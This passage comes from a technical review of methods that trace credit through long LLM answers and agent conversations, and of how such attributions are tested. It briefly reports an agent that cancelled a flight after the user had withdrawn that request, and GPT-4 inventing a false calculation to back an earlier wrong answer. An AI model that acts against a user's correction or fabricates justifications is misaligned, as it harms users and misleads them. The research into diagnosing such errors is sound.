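The bridge answer shows how this relates to CAGE. In this example, S1 and S2 are the reasoning, S3 is the final answer, and the shares from the CAGE table are assumed, for simplicity, to combine linearly. The initial round gives 0.05 to P1 and 0.15 to P2, leaving $\rho_0 = 0.8$ for the reasoning. Explaining the reasoning gives 0.55 to P1, 0.275 to P2 and 0.175 to S1. After one repetition, P1 has 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.49 and P2 has 0.37. These totals match those from CAGE's shorter formula and omit the same 0.14, which is still assigned to S1. Another repetition would add it, bringing the totals to 0.616 for P1 and 0.384 for P2.

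Pan and colleagues use one repetition in all their experiments because they found that more did not help. But their ablation shows little benefit from even one. On a set of multi-step questions, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.127 without repetition, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. The prompt's share of credit rose, but repetition would raise it whether or not the new credit was right, since text can get credit only from later text.

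On the variable-assignment task from the absorption experiment, the 10% of prompt tokens that FlashTrace scored highest contained 51% to 76% of the true evidence, compared with 14% to 25% for Information Flow Routes, the method it builds on. On simple retrieval, where an answer needs no chain of steps, the two methods were often close. We would expect this pattern if tracing through the reasoning helps, but the methods also differ in how they combine the scores for different tokens.

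With 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the next fastest method took over 38 minutes. This speed advantage depends on the length of the passage being explained. In a test on HotpotQA questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and AttnLRP took 2.6. FlashTrace requires the attention weights of every layer. For a model with 4 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens of context, storing them took 35 gigabytes of memory. Recomputing them when needed reduced this to 13 gigabytes but took 42% longer.

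Proximity measures how much of a token's information is present in the target vector. Pan and colleagues stress that this is not itself a causal effect. The vector may contain information that the model does not use for its next word. For example, the vector at "three" could contain the name of the bridge. Proximity also tracks what attention copies but not why a head attended to one token instead of another, so words that influenced the choice between the two years may get too little credit. And because the target is an internal vector, an analyst cannot use proximity to ask why the model wrote "1931" rather than "1934".

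Summing the target vectors can also cancel opposite contributions to two tokens. A version that handled every reasoning token separately did slightly better in deletion tests but took 11.2 seconds per example instead of 0.72. Pan and colleagues also report that FlashTrace performs poorly when evidence is spread thinly over many tokens, and that formatting and connecting words sometimes get more credit than their meaning justifies. In such cases, they recommend treating its scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

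### VTRACE: summing every path between tokens

Yuan and colleagues trace credit through the answers of models that read both images and text. Their method, VTRACE, scores each pair of tokens by how well the vector copied from the earlier token aligns with the whole update that attention makes at the later one. It then sums all paths:

$$R = (I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

This is the CAGE formula with $\gamma \hat{W}$ in place of $A$. The factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of long paths, and $\gamma = 1$ does not reduce that weight.

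Unlike $A$, the matrix $\hat{W}$ is not normalized by row. VTRACE divides every score by the largest score in the whole table. A token that depended only weakly on its context therefore keeps low scores, which avoids one of CAGE's problems. But credit no longer adds up to a fixed total, so a token can gain credit simply because many paths lead through it.

In its last step, VTRACE multiplies the credit that flows from a token to the output by one plus the credit that flows into it from earlier tokens. If two prompt tokens send the same credit to the output, but one has an inflow of 2 and the other has none, the first scores three times as high. Its score includes paths that start at earlier tokens and pass through it, and those paths also count toward the earlier tokens' scores. The scores can be used to rank tokens, but because of this double counting they are not shares of the total credit.

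In one of the paper's examples, the model answered a question about an image of an officer. Direct attribution ranked the officer's cap 164th among 176 image regions. Following the single strongest path raised the cap to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to 2nd. The cap's influence had passed through several generated words, including "wearing" and "badge".

The averages show the same pattern. Direct scores gave 58% of a generated token's credit to the 20 tokens just before it, but summing all paths gave them only 25%. The image's share of the credit for the final answer rose from 0.7% with direct links to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all paths. If these scores are right, tracing credit back one or two steps through the answer is far from enough when each step connects single tokens.

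Giving distant text more credit does not necessarily make attribution more accurate, so the effect of path summation has to be tested by ablation. With both image and text tokens in the ranking, removing path summation worsened the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. This is a much larger effect than repetition had for FlashTrace, but the two studies used different models, tasks and scores, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The best weight for long paths also depends on the underlying scores. VTRACE did best with $\gamma = 1$, but when Yuan and colleagues added path summation to Information Flow Routes, about 0.5 worked best. The theory does not determine the right value for a new method.

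VTRACE computes its table of pairs once and reuses it. Explaining every generated token instead of one passage raised the median time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds.

### Tokengeist: conversations with tools

An AI agent's answer can depend on information from many turns earlier. For example, a user gives a reason for cancelling a trip, and the agent looks up the booking with a software tool, summarises the result and later makes a promise based on its own summary. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such promises back to their sources.

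One program starts with a phrase in the agent's reply, scores all earlier turns with an ordinary attribution method and keeps the top three. If one of these is a user turn or a system instruction, the path ends there. If it is an agent turn, the program traces it in the same way. The model does not write tool results, so when the program reaches one, it moves to the agent's request that produced it and continues from there. At the end, it deletes every link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

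Tokengeist identifies sources but does not assign them shares of credit. If each sentence in the bridge example is treated as a turn, the strongest link from S3 is to S2, at 0.7, and no other link from S3 reaches 85% of that value. The only remaining link from S2 is to P1. Tokengeist would therefore return the chain from S3 to S2 to P1, which is the path by which the wrong year reached S3. It would also drop P2, even though the calculation in S3 needed the tram's year.

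In an airline conversation from the paper, the agent says that the customer's insurance will provide a full refund. Single-pass attribution gives its highest score to the preceding turn, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the agent's statement back through an earlier decision about eligibility to the customer's health reason and, through a tool result, to the user ID the customer gave at the start.

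Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 phrases from 685 agent conversations and measured source recall, the fraction of original sources that a method reaches. On the conversations from TauBench, a set of customer-service tasks for airlines and shops, source recall averaged 18% with single-pass attribution and 87% with Tokengeist across four models and two attention-based scores.

Adding only the fixed links between tool results and requests to single-pass attribution raised source recall by at most 4 points, so those links do not explain the increase. Distance alone does not explain it either. Single-pass attribution found 59% of sources that were one step from the phrase and within four turns of it. At ten or more turns, it found 19% of sources one step away and 0.4% of those at least four steps away. Tokengeist found 96% of that last group.

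However, some of the gap comes from the set-up, because single-pass attribution could return at most three turns while Tokengeist could return many more. For the same scores, a measure that also penalises wrong links shows a more modest rise, from about 18% to 54%.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the TauBench conversations that the open models explained, and its internal values are not public. The scores therefore reflect how another model reads the text, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 wrote it. Tang and colleagues checked this by having Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite the agent's turns and then explain their own text. Source recall still rose from 31% to 89% for Llama and from 27% to 91% for Qwen, but this test covered only cases where the rewritten conversation kept all the annotated sources.

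Tokengeist also helped locate the sources of errors. For phrases that annotators had marked as false or unsupported, its accuracy in finding the turns behind the error was about 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for single-pass attribution using the same attribution scores. In one case, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway. Annotators marked the original request, not the correction, as the source of this error. Tokengeist was much worse at finding the evidence the agent should have followed, scoring at most 0.28. In the bridge answer, it would similarly lead to P1 and probably miss that P2 had the right date.

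Tracing adds little time when the scores come from attention. On TauBench, explaining a phrase this way took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. With ContextCite, which reruns the model 64 times at every step, explaining a phrase took an average of 70 seconds on Qwen2.5-7B.

In a control experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the attribution scores with plain text similarity, which uses no information from inside the model. Source recall on TauBench still rose from 40% to 77%. Much of the task is therefore finding where the same content appeared earlier, which doesn't require information about what the model relied on. The reference answers don't record what the model relied on either. Language models drew up the source maps, and three authors reviewed a sample of 100 from an early version and accepted 95%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score means agreement with these annotations, not with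 the causes inside the model.

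## How can one tell whether an attribution over a long answer is right?

Nobody can look up the correct attribution for a real answer, so researchers check attributions indirectly. A deletion test shows whether a ranking finds text that the stored answer depends on. A planted-evidence test shows whether a ranking finds sentences that researchers put in the prompt and know to be relevant. A completeness test shows only whether the scores add up to the right total. A method can do well on one check and badly on another.

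### Deletion tests and the choice of target

The result of a deletion test depends on which score the researchers recompute. In the bridge example, blanking P1 lowers the log-probability of "1931" from −0.5 to −4.0, blanking P2 raises it to −0.2, and blanking both lowers it to −6.5. Suppose that the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 10 without P1, by 14 without P2 and by 25 without either. The two possible rankings then get these RISE scores (lower is better):

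| Sentence ranked first | Test scores "1931" | Test scores the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| P2 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

An attribution that correctly traces the wrong year to P1 would lose the test on the whole answer, because P2 supports more of the other words.

Nguyen recommends that a test change only the text that was eligible for credit and recompute the same score that the attribution explains. Published comparisons do not always do this. When Pan and colleagues compare FlashTrace with older methods, the older methods explain only the final answer, but the test scores the reasoning and the answer together.

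They also compared FlashTrace with a version that explains only the last token of the response. On HotpotQA, the last-token version had a RISE of 0.214, against 0.033 for the full method. They conclude that one token can't represent a long output. This may be true, but even a perfect explanation of the last token could do badly on a test that scores every token.

Liang and colleagues' curve also can't show evidence against an error, because they limit the rescaled score to between 0 and 1 and never let the curve rise. If removing P2 makes the wrong year more likely, the curve stays flat, as if P2 had no effect.

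The tests of CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace also rescore the stored answer. If the target is only "three", S2 still supplies the wrong year when P1 is blanked. A ranking that correctly traces most of the total influence on "three" to P1 would therefore score worse than one that puts P2 first.

### Unnatural prompts and shared blanks

By its last steps, a deletion test has replaced most of the prompt with filler. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh showed that such text can be highly unnatural for a chat model, so a sharp fall in the target score may be partly due to the unnatural text.

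*ICE* (2026) compared attributions with random rankings under several methods of removing or replacing text. The choice of method changed the results by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English configurations that used deletion, the attributions were "anti-faithful", which presumably means they did worse than random rankings.

A method has an advantage if it uses the same filler as the test. DeltaTrace divides up the difference between the score with the real prompt and the score when end-of-sequence tokens replace it. Those two scores are also the endpoints of the curve in its deletion test. An attribution based on changing 1931 to 1928 might be more useful for tracing the wrong date, but it would not have this advantage.

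Using the same filler doesn't guarantee a good result. In tests by Pan and colleagues, sentence replacement did much worse than FlashTrace, which uses no filler. However, they adapted their version of sentence replacement from code that uses end-of-sequence tokens.

The shared filler also can't explain why CAGE improves on the usual approach, because each comparison uses the same scores with and without tracing. Four of the five sets of scores that Walker and Ewetz used involve end-of-sequence tokens. The fifth, ReAGent, substitutes plausible words instead. For Qwen3-8B on multi-step questions, CAGE improved ReAGent's RISE from 0.307 to 0.233, about as much as it improved sentence replacement, from 0.305 to 0.230.

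### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some tests remove text at random instead of in order of rank, highest first. Zhao and Shan evaluated ReAGent with two such measures. The first keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, replaces the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. The second reverses the probabilities, so tokens with high scores are the most likely to be removed.

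Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified a flaw in this design. A method with higher scores keeps more text, so it may preserve the prediction better even if its scores are meaningless. They demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B on movie reviews. These are four of the eight methods they compared on the first measure (higher is better):

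| Method | Average number of tokens kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing (blanks one token's representation at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM (their own method) | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores came second out of eight.

Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average over its $m$ tokens equals a fixed share $\pi$:

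$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 would keep one of four tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps an average of 1.6 tokens, or 40%. The tokens' ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve.

With this correction, random scores came last on the first measure for both Llama and Mistral. They averaged 0.427 on one model and 0.365 on the other, compared with 0.505 and 0.467 for the best methods, and no method was clearly ahead. On the second measure, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan note that the methods outperformed random scores only when $\pi$ was above about half.

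Grad-ELLM had the best average on the second measure for both models, but the evidence in its favor is weak. On one model, its lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where removing text changed the output more than blanking the entire input did. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth of nine. Huang and Chan also used the same measures to choose how many layers it uses for each model and dataset.

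ReAGent did poorly after the correction, with the second-lowest average on the first measure for both models. This casts some doubt on its earlier success, but the comparison was not entirely fair, because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 rounds of replacement to save time, whereas Zhao and Shan's version had needed more than 100 on average.

Equalising the amount of text leaves other problems. The test replaces text with unnatural zero embeddings. For longer outputs, Huang and Chan score every fifth token and average the results, so a good average would not show that a method can explain a single wrong token.

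### Deletion results for CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace

CAGE did better than the usual approach in all 120 comparisons, which covered five sets of scores, four models, three datasets and two measures, RISE and MAS. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two datasets. Some gains were tiny, such as a fall in RISE from 0.185 to 0.184. The 120 results are not independent, because MAS is RISE plus a penalty and many comparisons use the same questions. Still, such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

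Better deletion scores did not always mean better recovery of known evidence. With Integrated Gradients and the larger Llama model, CAGE improved the RISE deletion score on the arithmetic problems from 0.429 to 0.412, but its coverage of the real problem sentences fell slightly, from 0.160 to 0.151.

FlashTrace had the lowest (best) RISE of six methods on 12 of 13 tasks. It led less consistently on MAS, where Information Flow Routes beat it on six tasks.

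Liang and colleagues then added DeltaTrace to the comparison. With Qwen3-8B, it had the lowest RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. It improved most over FlashTrace on competition mathematics, where RISE fell from 0.349 to 0.232. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 tasks and a lower MAS on 12.

These results show that DeltaTrace is good at predicting how blanking a prompt changes the probability of a stored response. Part of its lead may come from computing that same change, with the same filler and target as the test. A test with another filler, or one that scored a single wrong token, would show how well the advantage carries over.

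### Planted evidence

When an attribution scores poorly in a test on ordinary text, either the attribution or the test may be flawed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) addresses this problem for features inside a model. It compares pairs of sentences that differ by one sentiment word. Removing a positive word should make a positive verdict less likely, so the researchers know the direction of the effect in advance. If the test can't detect even this effect, a poor score on ordinary text is only weak evidence against the attribution.

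To check attributions over long answers, researchers usually plant the evidence in the prompt. One example is variable tracking, the task from the absorption experiment. The researchers know which variable assignments form the chain, and they count how many of the tokens in those assignments rank near the top by attribution score.

Unlike a deletion test, this check needs no filler, but it assumes that the model used the planted assignments. Pan and colleagues therefore keep only correct answers. This suits their purpose but excludes the cases where an analyst most needs an explanation. In the bridge prompt, the planted evidence for the opening year would be P2, which contains the correct date. An attribution that accurately traced the wrong "1931" to P1 would recover none of that evidence.

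### Two sets of results for the same task

The score also depends on which tokens compete for a place in the ranking. Both Pan and colleagues and Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same 100 examples of VT-H2-C3, a variable-tracking task with three parallel chains of two steps each. Their results are very different, as are those for VT-H4-C1, which has one chain of four steps. The table gives the percentage of evidence tokens among the top 10%:

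| Method | H2-C3, Pan and colleagues | H2-C3, Liang and colleagues | H4-C1, Pan and colleagues | H4-C1, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence replacement | 6 | 27 | 3 | 19 |
| AttnLRP | 21 | 83 | 23 | 71 |
| Information Flow Routes | 14 | 81 | 25 | 70 |
| FlashTrace | 70 | 72 | 76 | 68 |
| DeltaTrace | – | 94 | – | 71 |

In the first set of results, FlashTrace finds at least three times as much evidence as any older method. In the second, AttnLRP and Information Flow Routes do slightly better than FlashTrace.

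The appendices describe several differences, most of which can't explain the gap:

- **Target.** Both papers explain the tokens of the final answer. Pan and colleagues average the scores for the separate tokens. Adding the same scores instead would not change the ranking.
- **Negative scores.** Liang and colleagues set these to zero. Information Flow Routes produces no negative scores, yet its result rose from 14% to 81%.
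- **Repetitions.** Pan and colleagues trace credit back through the reasoning once, while Liang and colleagues do so three times. This affects only FlashTrace.
- **Eligible tokens.** Pan and colleagues rank the whole input, including the question and instructions. Liang and colleagues rank only the passage that contains the assignments.

Whether question and instruction tokens are ranked along with the passage could easily have a large effect on measured recovery. Suppose an input has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to the question and instructions and 40 are evidence in the passage. If those 100 tokens all score higher than the evidence, no evidence reaches the top 10%, and recovery is 0%. If only the 900 passage tokens are ranked, the same scores can put all 40 evidence tokens in the top 10%, which is now 90 tokens, and recovery is 100%.

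The choice of eligible tokens is therefore the most likely explanation, but neither paper tests it by changing that choice alone. Differences in code may also contribute. The two papers report the same results for the older methods on needle-in-a-haystack tasks, but Liang and colleagues may have reused the published figures, so the match doesn't establish that the code is equivalent.

The deletion results fit this explanation. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Information Flow Routes found only 25% of the evidence on VT-H4-C1, against 76% for FlashTrace, but had a slightly better RISE score, 0.102 against 0.110. If Information Flow Routes ranked the question highly, that would count as a mistake in the evidence test but could improve its deletion score, because blanking the question could quickly make the answer less likely.

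In the second set of results, where only passage tokens are ranked, AttnLRP recovers 83% and 71% of the evidence on these two tasks. Its scores for the passage seem to remain informative even though the reasoning receives most of the total credit. AttnLRP's low recovery after reasoning is therefore weaker support for the claim that absorption disrupts its ranking of the prompt and makes the original evidence hard to find.

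Deletion tests and planted-evidence tests can also favour different methods. On the three needle-in-a-haystack tasks that ask for several keys, FlashTrace had a lower (better) RISE than DeltaTrace, but DeltaTrace recovered more of the planted sentences. With two keys, for example, RISE was 0.068 for FlashTrace and 0.072 for DeltaTrace, while DeltaTrace recovered 67% of the evidence and FlashTrace recovered 46%. (FlashTrace used one repetition for the deletion test and three for the recovery test.) An analyst who wants to find source sentences would probably prefer DeltaTrace here.

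### Completeness and the quality of a ranking

Completeness is easy to check for a long answer because the check does not require knowing the correct evidence in advance, and a large gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in score reveals numerical error. But a correct total does not show that the method divided it correctly. A method that gave the whole score change to the word "the" would satisfy completeness. When the target is summed over the answer's tokens, the total can also be correct while the attributions reveal little about a single wrong token.

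A ranking can be useful even when the attributions' total is wrong, as Nguyen found in the deletion test on OLMoE-1B-7B. The attributions also beat random orders for 78% of target tokens in an insertion test, which starts with the text removed and restores the highest-scored tokens first. The rank correlation between the completeness gap (the size of the error in the total) and the advantage over random orders was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion. Larger gaps went with slightly worse rankings, but the relationship was too weak for the gap to be a good guide to ranking quality. The answers were short, so the relationship may differ for longer ones.

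### An impossibility theorem

Even an exact attribution can fail to answer an analyst's question. Nguyen reports that Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing on certain tasks, such as detecting whether a model relies on a misleading feature or finding a change to the input that would reverse a decision. A method is linear if its attribution for a sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

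A function with one input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input 1, and compare

$$F(x) = x, \qquad G(x) = x + 2x(1-x)$$

Both functions go from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at $x = 1$, the slope of $F$ is 1 and the slope of $G$ is −1, so a small increase in the input would raise $F$ and lower $G$ even though their attributions are the same. Because Integrated Gradients is linear, the example extends to functions of many inputs. Adding $2x(1-x)$ for one input reverses the effect of a small change in that input without changing any attribution.

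The theorem does not show that complete, linear methods fail on every task or for every model, and it doesn't cover methods that lack one of these two properties. Leave-one-out is linear but not complete, and CAGE is not linear because it discards negative scores and rescales the rest. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients also falls outside the theorem on OLMoE-1B-7B, where it is not complete in practice. A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable.

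## How do these obstacles distort the explanation of an error partway through an answer?

An engineer who wants to know why the bridge answer contains a wrong year and a wrong age faces nearly all of these obstacles at once, and each can lead to a different false conclusion.

### Where the error begins

The engineer should start at "1931", or at its last digit if the tokenizer splits years into single digits. S3 might seem the place to start because its claim is odder, but its subtraction is correct, and explaining "three" alone could prompt a search for a fault in the model's arithmetic. Explaining the whole answer at once would make P2 look like the main cause, because P2 supports more of the answer's words than P1 does.

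The onset is harder to find in an answer of several thousand tokens. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters that had failed to solve competition mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged each step of the solutions, and humans checked its judgements. Over 85% of the onsets fell in the first 30% of a solution, and the model's uncertainty rose sharply at these points. The measure of uncertainty was entropy:

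$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. In the bridge answer, the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.6, "1934" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Counting "everything else" as one token, the entropy is 0.90. At "three", which has a probability of 0.98, it is only 0.10. But entropy is only a hint, because the harmless word "therefore" has a probability of 0.3, so the entropy there may be higher than at the wrong year.

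Whether an error appears also depends partly on chance. In more than 20% of the failed solutions, Zhu and colleagues found at least one new continuation from the last correct step that reached the right answer. A system that samples tokens according to their probabilities will likewise write "1934" after "It opened in" 30% of the time. An attribution can explain why "1931" had a probability of 0.6, but not why this draw produced it. An engineer who forgets this may search the prompt for a decisive cause that doesn't exist.

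### Why the model wrote "1931"

Suppose the engineer holds S1 and "It opened in" fixed and tries four changes to the prompt. The scores, again invented, are the resulting drops in the log-probability of "1931" and in its margin over "1934":

| Change to the prompt | "1931" alone | "1931" minus "1934" |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out P1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Change the year in P1 to 1928 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Blank out P2 | −0.3 | −4.1 |
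| Change the opening year in P2 to 1938 | −0.1 | −5.1 |

Without the contrast, P2 scores close to zero, so the engineer could conclude that the model had not used P2 and try to fix the error by repeating the opening date in the prompt. The contrast shows that P1 outweighed P2, so labeling one date in the prompt as the design date and the other as the opening date might work better.

The choice of baseline also affects the explanation. An engineer who only blanked out P1 might suspect the designer's name, whereas changing the year alone points to the year. After changing the year, the engineer can also check more directly by looking at the model's new prediction. If "1928" gets a probability of 0.55, the model is copying the design year into a sentence about the opening.

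Letting the generated prefix share the credit would risk the self-attribution fallacy that Nguyen describes, because "opened" and "in" might receive most of it. But holding the prefix fixed hides how the model treated the verb "opened", which should have led it to P2. The engineer can test this separately by changing "It opened in" to "It was designed in" and comparing the margin between the two years before and after the change. A margin that barely moves would suggest that the model treats the two verbs alike. A large shift towards 1931 would mean that "opened" did favour 1934, but too weakly.

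Attention sinks can also distort the result. If the start-of-text marker receives most of the attribution, the year in P1 gets only a small share, and the engineer might conclude that the date came from the model's training data. Leaving the marker out of the explanation avoids this mistake.

### Is "three" a knock-on error?

In S3, the model is almost certain of "three", so a plain gradient would make all of the text look unimportant. Contrasting "three" with another number avoids this. Suppose S2 then gets 70% of the credit, as in the worked graph. Discarding that credit would make P2, whose date is correct, look like the most likely source of the error. Tracing the credit back through S2 instead gives P1 62%.

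The trace is only as reliable as the 70% score, which has two possible explanations. The model may have calculated "three" from the wrong year in S2, making it a knock-on error. Or it may have calculated "three" directly from the prompt, by subtracting the design year in P1 from the tram year in P2. S2 could still get a high score, for example because an attention head picked up P1's year from the vectors at S2's words. In that case the high score reflects only absorption, and correcting S2 would not correct S3.

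No attribution map of the original answer can settle this, because both explanations predict a map dominated by S2. The engineer has to change S2. The test is to replace "1931" in S2 with "1934", keep the prompt, S1 and "It was therefore" as they are, and rescore "three years old". It helps to repeat the test with another wrong year, such as 1928, and to record the probability of "six" as well, because 1934 minus 1928 is 6. The two explanations predict different results:

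| S2 in the rescored answer | Knock-on error: "three" | Knock-on error: "six" | Absorption: "three" | Absorption: "six" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| "It opened in 1934." | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| "It opened in 1928." | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

In the knock-on case, the log-probability of "three" falls from −0.02 to −3.2 when S2 is correct. The words "years old" hardly affect the total, since they are almost certain after "three". If the engineer rescored the whole of S3, its other words would dilute the result.

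*From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instruction-tuned models answered questions about obscure subjects. Replacing the first error in an answer halved the number of later errors, whether or not the replacement was true. A fall in "three" after the correction therefore doesn't show that the correct year made the difference, since any change to the sentence might have had the same effect. The row for 1928 gives much more specific evidence, because a rise in "six" when the year in S2 is 1928 shows that the model calculates with whatever year S2 contains.

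### What the rescoring test leaves open

A positive result shows that the word "three" depends on the year in S2, given this prompt and the rest of the answer. It doesn't explain why S2 contains that year, so the engineer still needs the comparisons for "1931".

A negative result is harder to interpret. P1 and S2 both contain 1931, so the probability of "three" might stay at 0.90 after the correction because P1 still supplies the year, even though S2 could have contributed to the original answer. The engineer can check by changing P1's year to 1928 and S2's to 1934, first separately and then together. If the probability stays high after either change alone but falls to 0.02 after both, each copy of 1931 was enough by itself to produce "three". Neither "knock-on error" nor "absorption" describes that case well.

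Rescoring also doesn't show what the model would have written. The word "therefore" presents S3 as an inference from S2, and the model might not have used it after a correct S2. It might have left out the bridge's age or made a different mistake. To find out, the engineer has to delete S3 and have the model write it again several times. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports experiments of this kind. The researchers kept the prompt the same, corrected wrong facts in a long answer or corrupted right ones, and had the model regenerate a later fact. The results supported the view that a model's accuracy in a long answer depends on what it has already written.

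### Snowballing

Researchers have studied knock-on errors mostly without attribution. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether a US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models usually committed to "yes" or "no" in the first token and justified the answer afterwards. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime, then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677.

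In new sessions, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to check the false claims from its own justifications. ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models could therefore often identify their errors, which suggests that the errors came from keeping the justification consistent with the first word of the answer. Asking the models to think step by step made the answers much more accurate, but an error early in the reasoning could still lead to others.

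The engineer can run the same check on the bridge answer without access to probabilities. In a new session, the engineer supplies P1 and P2 and asks how old the bridge was when the first tram crossed it. If the model replies that the bridge was new, the error in S3 probably didn't occur because the model was unable to answer the question. The result is only suggestive, though, because a direct question may lead the model to read the prompt differently.

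More recent tests change the input text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's past errors in its input make further errors more likely. Performance improved significantly when the input kept only the most recent turns, because this limits how many old errors the model can read. This works only if the task doesn't need the older text. Prompting the models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

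The evidence conflicts on whether self-conditioning depends on model size. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found it in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but it disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that the effect gets stronger in larger models. The difference may come from the tasks, since the first paper used a running sum with a dictionary lookup at each turn, while the second examined whole responses that the models had written themselves. An engineer can't tell from a model's size whether S3 is a knock-on error and has to test it.

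### What attribution maps of real errors look like

Work on machine translation had already measured how much credit goes to generated text. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to English-to-French models. For each new word, the contributions of the English source and the French text so far sum to 1. The source's share fell as the translation grew. It dropped sharply when Voita and colleagues replaced the French text so far with words from an unrelated sentence, even if the replacement was only one token. They interpret this drop as the model ignoring the source and continuing the French, as it does when it hallucinates.

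The gradual fall also occurred when the French text so far came from a correct human translation, so a large share for generated text is not in itself a sign of error. The sharp drop, however, suggests that bad text early in an answer can weaken the influence of the source on everything after it. Models trained with a method that exposes them to their own output kept a larger source share after a random beginning.

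Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, looked for a similar pattern in language models that answer from supplied documents. They distinguish linking words, such as "the" and "which", from substantive words, such as "preheated oven". In their examples, linking words depended mostly on words the model had just written in the same sentence, while substantive words also depended on the documents. Hallucinated substantive words depended mostly on the words just written, as linking words did. They conclude that the model had produced content as if it were merely connecting text.

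This conclusion rests on a few heat maps. The study doesn't report how often hallucinated words show the pattern or how often correct ones do. It does use the idea to build a detector, called SIRG, which works as follows:

1. Compute AttnLRP scores for every token of the answer.
2. Split the documents and the answer into fragments, and keep only the scores of nouns, verbs, names and other content words.
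3. Link each answer fragment to the earlier fragments that contributed most to it.
4. Give the fragment and its sources to a small language model, trained to judge whether the sources support the fragment.
5. Flag the answer if the share of unsupported fragments exceeds a threshold.

The tests used answers with human labels from the RAGTruth dataset and answers to Dolly-15k questions that GPT-4 had labelled. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine precision and recall:

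| Model that wrote the answers | Best earlier method | SIRG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (RAGTruth) | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama-13B (RAGTruth) | 75.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Dolly-15k) | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Dolly-15k) | 80.8 | 89.7 |

These scores may look better than they are. In the paper's discussion of the threshold, recall is the share of correct answers that pass. If the F1 scores use the same definition, a program that passed every answer would get an F1 of about 75% on the Llama-13B data, where 60% of the answers are correct.

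The scores also provide little evidence about the attribution pattern, because the small language model reads the fragments' text. It could detect a contradiction between a fragment and its source without any information about how strongly the two are linked. The detector worked best with 15 sources per fragment, and did worse with a rule that kept only the one or two strongest.

The pattern would not reveal where the error begins in the bridge answer. Nothing in S1 or "It opened in" supplies a year, so "1931" would draw on P1 and appear well supported by the prompt, even though P1 is about the wrong event. An engineer who treats a strong link to the prompt as a sign of accuracy would pass S2 and flag S3. The same rule could flag S3 even if both sentences were correct, because calculating S3 from S2 would still draw on nearby generated text.

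### When reasoning loses its earlier steps

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, compared maps of whole reasoning steps in correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. They start with the attention weight $a_{tk}$ that position $t$ gives to position $k$ and multiply it by the gradient of the loss at $t$:

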